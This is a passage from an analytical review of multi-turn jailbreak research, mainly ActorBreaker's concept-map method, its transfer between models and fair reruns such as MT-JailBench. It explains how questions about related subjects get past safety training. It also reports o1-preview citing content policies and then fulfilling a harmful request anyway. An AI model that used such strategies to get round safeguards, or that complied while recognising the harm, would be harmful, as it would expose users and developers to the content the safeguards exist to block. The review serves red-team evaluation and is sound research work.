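Some runs never finished. The English runs on Babylon took about three hours, but the Italian, German and French runs were still adding to the map when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. The model kept producing slight variations on earlier topics, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B failed to finish even in English. Llama 4 Scout strayed from Babylon to Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947.

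Whether a run finishes can vary between studies, even for the same language or model. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) reports completed Babylon maps in German and Italian with Llama 3.3 70B. In the same tests, gpt-oss-120b was still running at the six-hour limit, although it had finished in about an hour in the earlier study. A map can keep growing by adding repeated or off-topic entries, so its size is a poor sign of completeness.

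### What several runs add

Combining runs helps. One way is to keep only what the runs agree on. Giordano and Razniewski took the entities common to runs 1 to 3, and did the same for runs 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. These three shorter lists had close matches for 75% of their entities, compared with 58.3% for single runs.

The second is to keep everything. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples in total, and an average run produced 11,671, or about 22% of them. Around 61% of the triples appeared in only one run, and 1,160 appeared in all ten. Different wordings of the same fact inflate the total, but a single run still misses much of what the model can produce.

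A red team looking for untested questions would want the results of every run, including the oddities. Someone who wants to know what the model reliably associates with a subject would keep only the results that the runs share. Agreement between runs doesn't show that a fact is true, because a model can repeat the same mistake. This study didn't check accuracy.

Using several models widens a map further. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedias from memory, all starting from Vannevar Bush. Among the first 120,000 subjects from each, the three had only 7.3% in common. Models differ less on a narrow subject. For Babylon, counting only the models that finished, the Jaccard index between runs by different models was 0.27, not far below the 0.33 for repeated runs of one model. A harmful target is usually a narrow subject, so the Babylon figure is probably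 the better guide. It gives some support to Ren and colleagues' assumption that a map from one model can be used against another.

### What follows for harmful topics

None of these studies mapped a harmful subject, so applying their results to concept maps is an inference. The most secure part of that inference is that one map is only a sample. Suppose an actor appears in a fifth of all maps, as the Celestial Bull did. If each map is an independent draw, the chance of missing that actor in all *n* maps is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% for one map, which is all ActorBreaker draws, 51% for three and 11% for ten.

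Obscure actors are the most likely to vary, which is unfortunate for a red team because its members could have thought of the famous ones themselves.

ActorBreaker's tree could be more stable than a GPTKB map in one respect. Half of the 20 missing Babylon entities were lost because an earlier link had dropped out, and a tree with only one layer of names has no long chains to break. But ActorBreaker also collects far fewer names, so its results depend more on which ones the model happens to produce.

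False links are likely too, and most will probably resemble the McKinley error, in which the actor is real but the connection is wrong. The publisher's model might correctly name the typesetter but claim that the last chapter is a diary. Such errors matter less in red-teaming, because a conversation that starts from a false clue can still lead to the ending of the novel, and the judge scores only what the tested model reveals. They matter more to anyone who reads the map as a record of facts.

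Safety training may make a model refuse to list things it knows, an uncertainty that doesn't arise with Babylon. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect safety training is the reason, though they didn't test this.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. It studied Tulu 3 8B, a small model whose developers published its safety-training data, which let the researchers identify 36 topics it had learned to refuse. Their program repeatedly gets the model to name sensitive topics, then checks whether it refuses requests about them. The program found 83% of the 36 topics, while simply asking the model for a list found 77%. Both methods found every topic in the plainly harmful categories,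 such as misinformation and malicious use. The topics they missed were mostly harmless, such as requests for the model to share a dream.

This is encouraging, but the topics were broad headings rather than named actors, and a model could list every heading while leaving out most of the names beneath them. The result also didn't hold for a version of DeepSeek-R1, where simply asking missed politically sensitive topics that the program found. A short map of a harmful topic is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have learned little about the subject or its training may keep it from listing what it learned.

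## Why can questions about related subjects escape safety training?

A concept map can be useful even if it is incomplete and partly wrong, because a tester needs only one line of questioning that the model hasn't learned to refuse. Ren and colleagues argue that there are many of these, because pre-training covers many more people, books and events than safety training does, so ordinary questions can be about things that only pre-training covered.

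### Natural and malicious shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it later receives. Ren and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a malicious distribution shift, an attacker alters a harmful request, for example by putting it in an unusual format or hiding it behind a pretence. In a natural distribution shift, the question is harmless in itself but related in meaning to something harmful.

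The publisher's model has learned to refuse the request "Reveal how *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock* ends". The publisher would have had no reason to train it to refuse a question about how typesetters lay out a court transcript, because that question isn't a request for the ending, even a disguised one.

*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap more exactly, using nested regions of text. The largest region is all possible text. Inside it is the text that makes sense, and inside that is the text that resembles pre-training data. The examples used in safety training usually form a small region within the pre-training region. Disguised requests mostly fall outside the pre-training region, while natural questions fall inside it but outside the small region where the model has learned to refuse.

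For a harmful request *x*, they define the related natural prompts as the set

T(*x*, ε) = {*x*′ ∈ D_nat : 1 − cos(Enc(*x*), Enc(*x*′)) < ε}.

D_nat is the text that could naturally occur in the training data, Enc turns a text into an embedding, and ε sets how far from the original request a prompt may be. If ε is 0.3, for example, the set contains every natural prompt whose cosine similarity with the request is above 0.7.

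The distinction between natural and malicious shifts is less clear in practice. ActorBreaker's attacker model writes questions aimed at the harmful target, so they aren't a random sample of what curious people ask. In an optional step, it also rewrites refused questions to look less harmful. By Ren and colleagues' definition, this rewriting seems closer to a malicious shift than a natural one.

### Related questions in single messages

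If the explanation is right, related questions should sometimes get past safety training even when sent on their own, outside a longer conversation. Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 100 harmful targets from JailbreakBench, a public collection. GPT-4o refused all 100 when asked directly. The researchers then had a model write about 1,000 related questions per target, without telling it to look for jailbreaks, and sent each question as a separate message.

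For 89 of the 100 targets, at least one question got a harmful answer. On average, though, only about 36 of the 1,000 questions did. Safety training therefore seems to have covered most of the related subjects, but a large enough search will usually find scattered exceptions.

Some of those exceptions don't involve related subjects. When the researchers had a model paraphrase the original requests, at least one of 1,000 versions worked for 67 targets. A paraphrase asks for the same thing, so these failures suggest the safety-trained model had partly learned to recognise particular wordings.

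Two other results fit the explanation better. In tests on GPT-3.5, the questions succeeded less often as they became more similar to the original request, as expected if refusals are most reliable near the training examples. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, the success rate of the natural questions fell only from 95% to 84%, while that of a leading method that searches for effective wordings fell from 93% to 5%. The natural questions evidently depend less on exact phrasing.

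However, these questions are less innocent than most questions from a concept map, because they contain details from harmful answers that a model without safety training wrote. Addepalli and colleagues think these details make a harmful reply more likely. A question about a typesetter contains no such details. The experiment shows that the gap exists in single messages, but it probably doesn't show how often a map's questions would work if sent one at a time.

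### What Llama Guard 2's scores measure

Ren and colleagues offer three pieces of their own evidence. One comes from Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, which estimates the probability that a message is unsafe. They ran it on the original harmful requests and on the questions that several multi-turn methods had sent to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ActorBreaker's questions scored much lower than both the original requests and Crescendo's questions.

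This shows that a filter reading the questions would probably miss many of them. It doesn't show that the questions are natural, because the classifier estimates harm, not resemblance to pre-training data, and a well-disguised request could also get a low score. Addepalli and colleagues measure naturalness more directly, using the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Their questions scored about the same as the original requests and higher than prompts from rival methods.

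A low score doesn't explain success either. As conversations went on, questions from another method, Chain of Attack, scored even lower than ActorBreaker's, but that method succeeded much less often. Ren and colleagues say its questions had drifted away from the harmful target. An effective question therefore has to look harmless while staying relevant to that target.

The classifier is also rather lenient. When judging answers, it found fewer successful attacks than human annotators did, so it could well be missing harm in the questions too.

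### Transfer between models

The second piece of evidence is that the same questions GPT-4o drafted in advance work on different models. Ren and colleagues compared sending them unchanged with letting the attacker model adapt them to the tested model's real replies.

| Tested model | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.5% | 78.5% | 13.0 |
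| Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.0% | 85.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 84.5% | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Average | 72.7% | 81.2% | 8.5 |

The average without adaptation slightly overstates how well the method works because it includes GPT-4o, which was both the attacker and a tested model. Excluding GPT-4o lowers the averages to 70.8% without adaptation and 80.4% with it, which is still a small difference. Adaptation helped most with Claude and least with the two OpenAI models. This may mean that GPT-4o predicts OpenAI models' replies best.

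The rate without adaptation is also the fairer test of natural distribution shift, since it leaves out the rewriting of refused questions. Most of the success doesn't depend on that rewriting.

The reason the questions transfer between models is less clear. Ren and colleagues credit similar pre-training data, which would give the models similar associations. But developers' safety training may also be similar, covering the same kinds of explicit requests and leaving the same gaps. Either similarity, or both together, would produce this table. Their explanation depends on both, because a shared association is a weakness only if safety training doesn't cover it.

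### A model that noticed the harm

As a third piece of evidence, Ren and colleagues report that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, mentioned following OpenAI's content policies in its reasoning, then listed how to fulfil the request anyway. They take this as a reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects what determines its answer.

They illustrate the conflict with one conversation and don't count how often it occurred, so the example shows only that the conflict can happen. The example also doesn't fit well with their main explanation. If safety training had never covered the subject, the model should have failed to see a problem, but it recognised the harmful intent and still answered.

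That looks more like the other weakness that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in *Jailbroken*, a conflict between following the user's instructions and obeying safety rules. Recognising a harmful request and refusing it may be partly separate skills, and a conversation could make a model less likely to refuse without making it worse at recognising harm.

An experiment on defences also suggests that narrow training data is only part of the problem, because the training method mattered at least as much as the breadth of the data. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on refusals placed inside ActorBreaker conversations cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 32%. Circuit Breaker, a training method that works on a model's internal representations, cut it to 28% with single-message data alone. Adding the conversations reduced it further, to 16.5%.

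### Accumulated context or organised intent?

None of this explains why ActorBreaker uses conversations, but longer ones work better. When Ren and colleagues raised the limit from two questions to five, the success rate rose from 51% to 84.5% on GPT-4o and from 74% to 85.5% on Llama 3 70B. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn test conversations, also reports higher success for conversations than for single messages with the same harmful aims. However, the single messages were produced by a different method, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference.

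*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn methods, sets out two competing hypotheses for how more turns could help an attacker. Under the accumulation hypothesis, a long history weakens a model's safety behaviour regardless of what the conversation contains. Under the organisation hypothesis, success depends on how the attacker arranges the harmful intent across the conversation, even when the amount of text stays the same.

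To separate the two, Li and colleagues ran controlled tests on two other methods, FITD and MRCJ. For FITD, they compared three ways of pursuing the same targets: asking directly, repeating the request with minor changes for up to ten turns, and holding an organised conversation.

| Tested model | Direct request | Repeated request | Organised conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
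| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added only 2 to 6 points, so extra turns alone achieved little. But this is a weak test of the accumulation hypothesis, because in a conversation made up of refused requests, the earlier refusals may make the model more likely to refuse again. The organised conversation also brings in related subjects, which the other two conditions lack. Its advantage could come from the arrangement, the subjects or both, so the result fits Ren and colleagues' explanation equally well.

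The MRCJ test has better controls. Before each of 50 harmful targets, the attacker asked a fixed number of preliminary questions, using a planned order, a shuffled order, or a series of mild questions that did not progress. The shuffled version covered the same range of questions as the planned one, and the mild version provided about the same amount of context.

Averaged over seven models, the success rate was 89% with the planned order, 77% with mild questions only and 60% with the shuffled order. The order therefore matters, but on five of the seven models mild questions alone came within 10 points of the planned order, and on two of those they matched it. Mild questions alone did much worse on Llama 3 (46%, against 82% with the planned order) and Gemma 2 9B (48% against 72%).

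Even the 46% on Llama 3 is substantial. Li and colleagues record all of it as a gain, which suggests that undeveloped context accounted for much of the effect. In their summary, they say effectiveness depends more on organisation than on matched increases in context or queries. Their more cautious formal finding, that organisation appears to contribute something beyond the volume of context, fits the numbers better. The accumulation hypothesis remains a partial explanation, especially for weaker models.

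All seven models are fairly small and old, so it is unclear how well either hypothesis applies to current ones. Organisation made more difference on the more resistant of the seven, which is some reason to expect it to matter more as safety training improves.

A conversation can also contain a lot of unnecessary material. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing one earlier exchange at a time from conversations that had produced a harmful answer. The final answer was still harmful after 52.9% of the removals.

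### The clues and the plan

Li and colleagues separately tested ActorBreaker under its older name, ActorAttack. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker model and tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on 400 HarmBench targets. In one part, they varied the number of actors from one to five. In the other, they kept three actors and removed the planned line of reasoning from the actor to the target.

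More actors helped on all three models, but each extra one helped less. Removing the planned reasoning caused a "substantial degradation" on all three. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is the main mechanism and that extra actors mostly raise the chance of finding a conversation that works.

This is the most direct evidence on how the map and the conversation compare, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The researchers removed the "reasoning chains" according to the main text, but "self-talk" according to the appendix. These are different steps in ActorBreaker. The attacker model first plans how the topics will develop, and then, in self-talk, it drafts the questions and predicts the replies. Both steps belong to the conversation rather than the map, so the broad conclusion still holds, but it is unclear whether the plan or the drafting matters more.

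The diminishing returns also appear in Ren and colleagues' results. They tested each of the six actor types separately, with three actors per type, and then combined the types one by one. On GPT-4o, creation actors alone succeeded for 44% of targets, and all six types together for 80%. If the types succeeded independently of one another, their separate rates (44%, 50%, 52%, 42%, 44% and 32%) would give a combined rate of

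1 − (0.56 × 0.50 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.56 × 0.68) ≈ 97%.

The actual figure is well below this, so the types tend to succeed on the same targets, and some targets resist all of them. Ren and colleagues argue that the increase from 44% to 80% shows the value of different types. But it also reflects an increase from 3 actors to 18. To show that variety matters, they would have to compare these results with those from 18 actors of a single type.

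The map is clearly useful in large part because it provides extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran ActorBreaker with no restarts from another actor and at most ten exchanges in total. Its success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points across four models, more than halving on each. The tighter limit on exchanges may account for some of that drop.

Methods without a map can also produce varied attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared a method that lists different strategies in advance with Crescendo's way of writing questions, which follows one fixed strategy and relies on chance for variety. Over 15 runs, the two had similar success rates. Listing strategies made the opening messages slightly more varied, but most of this difference disappeared over the whole conversation. Neither method uses a concept map, so the result applies to ActorBreaker only by analogy, but it suggests that different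 starting points can lead to much the same conversation.

In the same study, question-writing explained more of the variation in success than any other component of the methods. Crescendo's question-writing did best, and replacing it with another method's reduced success substantially. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because Crescendo generates each question based on the previous answer, whereas ActorBreaker drafts its questions in advance.

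The conversation therefore probably accounts for most of ActorBreaker's success on any single attempt, while the map mainly provides more attempts and some variety among them. No one can yet say what percentage each contributes, because even the one-actor version in Li and colleagues' test starts from a clue. A better experiment would give the same attacker model the same target and number of attempts, but no actor. If the attacker did nearly as well, the map would add little beyond a convenient way to start a conversation.

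## How often does the method succeed when comparisons are fair?

ActorBreaker's highest success rates come from the researchers who invented it. Other teams that reran the method got lower rates, sometimes far lower. They often allowed fewer attempts, used weaker attacker models or chose stricter judges.

### The original experiment

Ren and colleagues tested six models on HarmBench. They used GPT-4o as both attacker model and judge, and gave each target three actors. The paper compares ActorBreaker with ten other methods. The table shows the two that also use conversations, and ReNeLLM, the most successful of the single-message methods.

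| Tested model | ActorBreaker | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | 60.0% | 25.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 62.0% | 18.8% | 69.5% |
| o1-preview | 60.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.5% | 38.0% | 15.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 60.0% | 25.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 24.5% |
| Average | 77.7% | 49.3% | 19.3% | 50.8% |

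The paper's text gives averages of 45.0% for Crescendo and 18.3% for Chain of Attack, which differ from those in the table. The table's averages match the individual figures. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking, since ActorBreaker leads by more than 25 points either way.

The human annotators' verdicts gave a success rate of 88% on GPT-4o and 80% on Llama 3 8B, each six points higher than the automated judge's, so a lenient judge is not an obvious explanation for these rates. ActorBreaker also averaged fewer exchanges per target (8.7) than Crescendo (11.8) or Chain of Attack (20.4), so its higher success rate did not come from sending more messages.

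The experiment doesn't establish whether the competing methods performed as well as they could. The appendix lists settings for five of the single-message methods but none for Crescendo or Chain of Attack, so readers can't tell how many retries those two were allowed.

### Five methods under the same rules

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, published in May 2026, to remove this kind of doubt. They reran five multi-turn methods (ActorBreaker, Crescendo, Chain of Attack, FITD and X-Teaming) on 159 HarmBench behaviours. Every method used the same attacker, Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 32B.

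They set two budgets, both of which limit a conversation to five turns. An exchange is one message to the tested model plus its reply.

- The generous budget allows 50 exchanges per target. ActorBreaker gets five actors and moves to the next one whenever a conversation fails.
- The limited budget allows 10 exchanges per target. ActorBreaker gets one actor, and the test ends if that conversation fails. A method may retry a question up to three times.

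They also scored the answers in two ways. One used each method's own type of judge, which for ActorBreaker is a judge using the five-point scale. The other counted a success only if three different judges agreed. ActorBreaker's results were as follows.

| Tested model | Generous budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
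| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 43.4% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 25.8% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 23.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 18.9% |

Even the generous rates are 20 to 27 points lower than the original rates on the three models that both teams tested, although ActorBreaker used five actors here instead of three. The most likely reason is the attacker model. Qwen 2.5 32B is weaker than GPT-4o, so it may produce fewer useful actors or write worse questions about them. Zhang and colleagues used only one attacker model, so their results can't confirm this.

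### From 64.8% to 19.5%

Against GPT-4o, ActorBreaker succeeded on 103 of the 159 targets with the generous budget and its own judge. The limited budget reduced that to 49, and requiring three judges to agree reduced it to 31 (19.5%). Counted this way, the limited budget accounts for 54 of the 72 lost successes and the three-judge requirement for 18.

The number of successes each change removes depends on which is applied first. If the judges come first, requiring agreement removes 34 of the 103 successes, leaving 69, and the limited budget then removes 38, leaving 31. The proportions vary less. In either order, the limited budget leaves a little under half of the successes and the extra judges leave about two-thirds. Together, the two changes leave about 30% of the original successes.

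The pattern is similar for the other three models. The strictest measurement produces a figure that is 30% of the generous one for GPT-5 and Llama 3 70B, and 36% for Llama 3 8B.

### Why extra attempts raise the score

If one conversation succeeds with probability *p*, and conversations about the same target succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *k* conversations succeeds is

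1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

On GPT-4o, ActorBreaker succeeded for 30.8% of targets with one actor and 64.8% with five. The extra tries more than doubled the success rate without making any single conversation better. Five independent tries at the one-actor rate would have succeeded for 1 − 0.692⁵ ≈ 84% of targets. The actual rate was lower because the method fails on some targets whichever actor it uses.

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one harmless conversation in 20 as a success. A target that never produces anything harmful then has a 5% chance of being counted as a success after one conversation and about a 23% chance after five (1 − 0.95⁵).

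The MT-JailBench figures partly fit this. On the two Llama models, at least one of the three judges rejected about a quarter of ActorBreaker's successes under the limited budget, and about 40% under the generous one. But on GPT-4o and GPT-5 the share hardly changed, so accumulated mistakes can't be the full explanation.

One remedy is to allow several attempts but check each reported success. Li, Han and colleagues did this with human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench targets, for 30 minutes apiece. A human reviewer checked the conversations the testers thought had worked, and GPT-4o then filtered the remaining ones. The testers succeeded on 52% to 88% of targets, depending on which of four specially hardened models they attacked. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated success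 rates directly, because the set-ups differ.

### What the judges disagree about

All three MT-JailBench judges are GPT-4o with different instructions. The five-point judge gives a 5 only when the answer fulfils the request completely. The judge from FITD checks whether the answer contains specific harmful details that address the request, regardless of any warnings. The judge from Chain of Attack is looser in one respect, because its instructions include an example in which a model that first refuses and then gives partial help counts as jailbroken.

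Zhang and colleagues found that the five-point judge generally gave the lowest success rates. ActorBreaker's losses are therefore surprising, because it already used that judge. Its success rate on GPT-4o still fell by 21.4 percentage points, a third of its successes, when the votes of the two more lenient judges were also counted. Those two must have rejected some answers that the five-point judge accepted. Crescendo, scored on the same five-point scale, lost only 9.4 points on GPT-4o.

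One possible reason is that a conversation that starts from an actor may drift and end with an answer that sounds harmful but doesn't quite match the target. Judges could easily disagree about such an answer. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

FITD had the largest drop, from a success rate of 86.8% on GPT-4o by its own judge to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge developed alongside a method may overfit to it, learning to approve whatever that method typically produces.

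### A different ranking

With the limited budget and three judges, the five methods compare like this.

| Tested model | ActorBreaker | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.6% | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% |

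ActorBreaker comes fourth on two models and last on the other two. Some of these gaps could easily be due to chance, such as ActorBreaker's three-target lead over FITD on GPT-4o. Crescendo's self-judged rate on GPT-4o even rose by five points when its budget shrank, which is probably random variation. But chance cannot plausibly explain Crescendo's 48-point lead over ActorBreaker on GPT-4o, where ActorBreaker led by 22.5 points in the original experiment.

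The limited budget is arguably unfair to ActorBreaker, which is meant to use several actors as clues but here gets only one. If the tested model refuses nothing, the conversation ends after five of the ten allowed exchanges, even though the remaining five would be enough for a second actor. Results under this budget therefore measure how well a single ActorBreaker conversation works, which is useful to know but leaves out most of what the map contributes.

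The generous budget with three judges is a better test of the whole method, and ActorBreaker does somewhat better there, though it still comes fourth on three of the four models. On GPT-4o, for example, it reaches 43.4%, compared with 72.6% for X-Teaming and 64.8% for Crescendo. On GPT-5 it comes second with 25.8%, behind X-Teaming at 37.7% and ahead of Crescendo at 19.0%. Fresh starting points may be more useful against a model that resists most conversations, but one result on one model is weak evidence for that.

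### Lower rates in other reruns

In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) allowed one attempt per target. They kept GPT-4o as ActorBreaker's attacker model, left out the optional step that adapts the questions, and used HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. ActorBreaker succeeded on 7.7% of targets against Qwen 2.5 3B, 9.6% against Llama 3.1 8B and 11.5% against GPT-4.1 mini.

The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between these rates and the original ones. At a 9.6% success rate per try, at least one of three independent tries would succeed about 26% of the time, whereas Ren and colleagues reported 68% for the slightly older Llama 3 8B with three actors and no adaptation. Feng and colleagues also cut off answers after 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) on the two smaller models and 500 on GPT-4.1 mini, which leaves less room for the detail that judges look for. But the limit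 applied to every method, and Crescendo still succeeded 34% to 48% of the time.

Their results for gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, show how much depends on the judge. All three of these rates describe the same ActorBreaker conversations on HarmBench:

| Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" | 91.7% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 14.1% |
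| GPT-4o mini with a detailed rubric | 3.2% |

The model answered the last question in nine conversations out of ten, but the answers rarely fulfilled the target request. Feng and colleagues attribute this to drift. In one of their examples, the target is identity theft, but the conversation ends with a harmless question about modern security practices. ActorBreaker ranks first among the methods they tested on this model when every non-refusal counts as a success, but it ranks well behind Crescendo according to the other two judges.

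Only roughly 12 conversations succeeded against Qwen 2.5 3B. Half of them also succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, and three-quarters against GPT-4.1 mini. This supports the idea that models share weaknesses, though the sample is very small.

Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Reject, Remember, Retry*) allowed 20 messages per run and used two Mistral models from early 2024 as attackers. Across six tested models, ActorBreaker succeeded on 2.2% to 7.8% of HarmBench targets in one run, and on 2.2% to 13.3% when a success in any of five runs counted. Crescendo did no better, succeeding on 1.1% to 6.7% in one run. Because two quite different methods both scored this low, the old attacker models or the judge are more likely causes than a flaw in either method.

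The results for GPT-4o, which three of the teams tested, show how little a success rate means without its conditions.

| Study | Attacker model | ActorBreaker's attempts | Judge | ActorBreaker | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 actors | GPT-4o, score of 5 | 84.5% | 62.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, generous | Qwen 2.5 32B | 5 actors | GPT-4o, score of 5 | 64.8% | 74.2% |
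| Zhang and colleagues, limited | Qwen 2.5 32B | 1 actor | Three GPT-4o judges | 19.5% | 67.3% |
| Novikova and colleagues, five runs | Mistral Large | 20 messages per run | CompassJudge 32B | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Novikova and colleagues, one run | Mistral Large | 20 messages | CompassJudge 32B | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The reruns are also biased, because researchers introducing a new method have more reason to tune their own method than anyone else's. Feng's and Novikova's teams were each introducing one and used ActorBreaker as a baseline to beat, just as Ren's team had used Crescendo. MT-JailBench is less exposed to this problem because its main purpose is comparison, although it also proposes a new method, which combines parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming.

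### HarmNet's baselines

Narula and colleagues report that HarmNet, the method with the layered map, succeeded on 68.6% of targets with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on 91.5% to 99.6% with five other models. In their abstract, they highlight the result on Mistral 7B, where HarmNet reached 99.4%, 13.9 points more than the best rival, ActorBreaker (85.5%).

The 85.5% is doubtful. Ren and colleagues didn't test Mistral 7B, but they reported exactly 85.5% for Llama 3 70B. Two other Mistral figures in the HarmNet paper, 62.0% for Crescendo and 66.0% for a single-message method called CodeAttack, also match their results for Llama 3 70B. Three matches in the same column suggest that somebody copied results for the wrong model. If so, the 13.9-point lead compares HarmNet on one model with ActorBreaker on another.

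The column for Llama 3 8B also seems to be copied, this time from results for the right model. Six rival methods appear in both papers, with identical figures. Reusing published results is common and saves money, but it means that HarmNet and its rivals probably weren't scored by the same judge or given the same number of attempts. HarmNet also had the advantage of practising on the tested model.

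On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether HarmNet beats ActorBreaker depends on which ActorBreaker figure is right. Narula and colleagues list 66.5% for ActorBreaker, slightly below HarmNet's 68.6%, but the ACL version of the ActorBreaker paper reports 78.5%, which would put HarmNet about ten points behind. Narula and colleagues cite the earlier preprint, which may explain the difference.

HarmNet may still be the stronger method, but showing it would take a rerun like MT-JailBench, which did not include HarmNet.

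### Current models

Nobody appears to have published ActorBreaker's success rate on the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in the reruns are GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20B, both more than a year old. Under the same rules, ActorBreaker succeeded about half as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o. Some of that drop may come from filters around the model, because Zhang and colleagues tested the whole commercial service.

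They also tried Crescendo and X-Teaming on a wider range of models, with 20 exchanges per target, no restarts and the five-point judge.

| Tested model | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% |

All four newer models resist attacks better than GPT-4o, but how much better varies widely by model and by attack method. On the Claude models, X-Teaming almost never works, while Crescendo works on a fifth to a third of targets. A developer who tested only with X-Teaming would greatly overestimate the models' resistance. Because results differ so much between methods, neither column is a good guide to how ActorBreaker would do.

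Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, ran a broader survey of 37 attack methods, both single-message and multi-turn, on 20 models. The average success rate was 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.9% for GPT-5.2, 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.5% for DeepSeek V3.2. Such averages depend heavily on the choice of methods. On Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, one method succeeded 1.5% of the time and X-Teaming 90.5%. (In MT-JailBench, X-Teaming's rate on the same model was 62.3%, so the set-up matters here too.)

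Tests on models from 2026 are scarcer and harder to interpret. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes five multi-turn conversations with each of three models. Two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, one against Gemini 3.1 Pro and one against GPT-5.2. Two successes in five conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. Three of the four successes came in the first round, before the conversation could have made any difference.

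In the same experiment, the attacker model sometimes refused to write its next message, which lost three rounds against Gemini and made Gemini look safer than it may be. A newer attacker model with stronger safety training might also refuse to draw a concept map, and the test would then record a failed attack when no attack had taken place.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives the most recent figures, counting a success only if at least four of five judges agree. The strongest approach, an automated search that keeps revising its prompts, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. These rates look lower than they would on the usual measure, which is the share of targets for which any attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, ten tries at 8.5% would produce at least one success for about 59% of targets.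 The real figure would be lower because some targets resist every attempt. None of the four families of attack in the study uses a concept map.

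## What do red teams gain from such maps?

A concept map gives a red team starting points it might not have thought of. The main benefit is broader coverage, meaning that a test examines more of what could go wrong. Success rates measure coverage poorly, because a target counts once however many ways a tester finds to reach it. Suppose the publisher's model reveals the ending of *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock* in one conversation about the agent and in another about the typesetter. The score is the same as if only one conversation had revealed it, but the developer may have two gaps to close.

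### Many prompts, few subjects

The size of a test set is no better a guide. A tester could write 500 slightly reworded questions about the agent's sequel and learn only whether the model gives away the ending when people ask about sequels.

Published test sets have a milder version of this problem. RedQueen, a collection of multi-turn conversations, fits 1,400 harmful aims into 40 templates to make 56,000 conversations. *MultiBreak* reports that only 656 distinct aims remain once near-duplicates are removed, which is an average of about 85 conversations per aim. None of the four earlier multi-turn collections it examines keeps more than 76% of its aims. These numbers depend on how similar two aims must be to count as duplicates, and *MultiBreak* is itself a rival collection.

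Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so testing 40 versions of a request can show whether a refusal is consistent. It can't show how the model responds to subjects that nobody included in the tests.

### What the six actor types add

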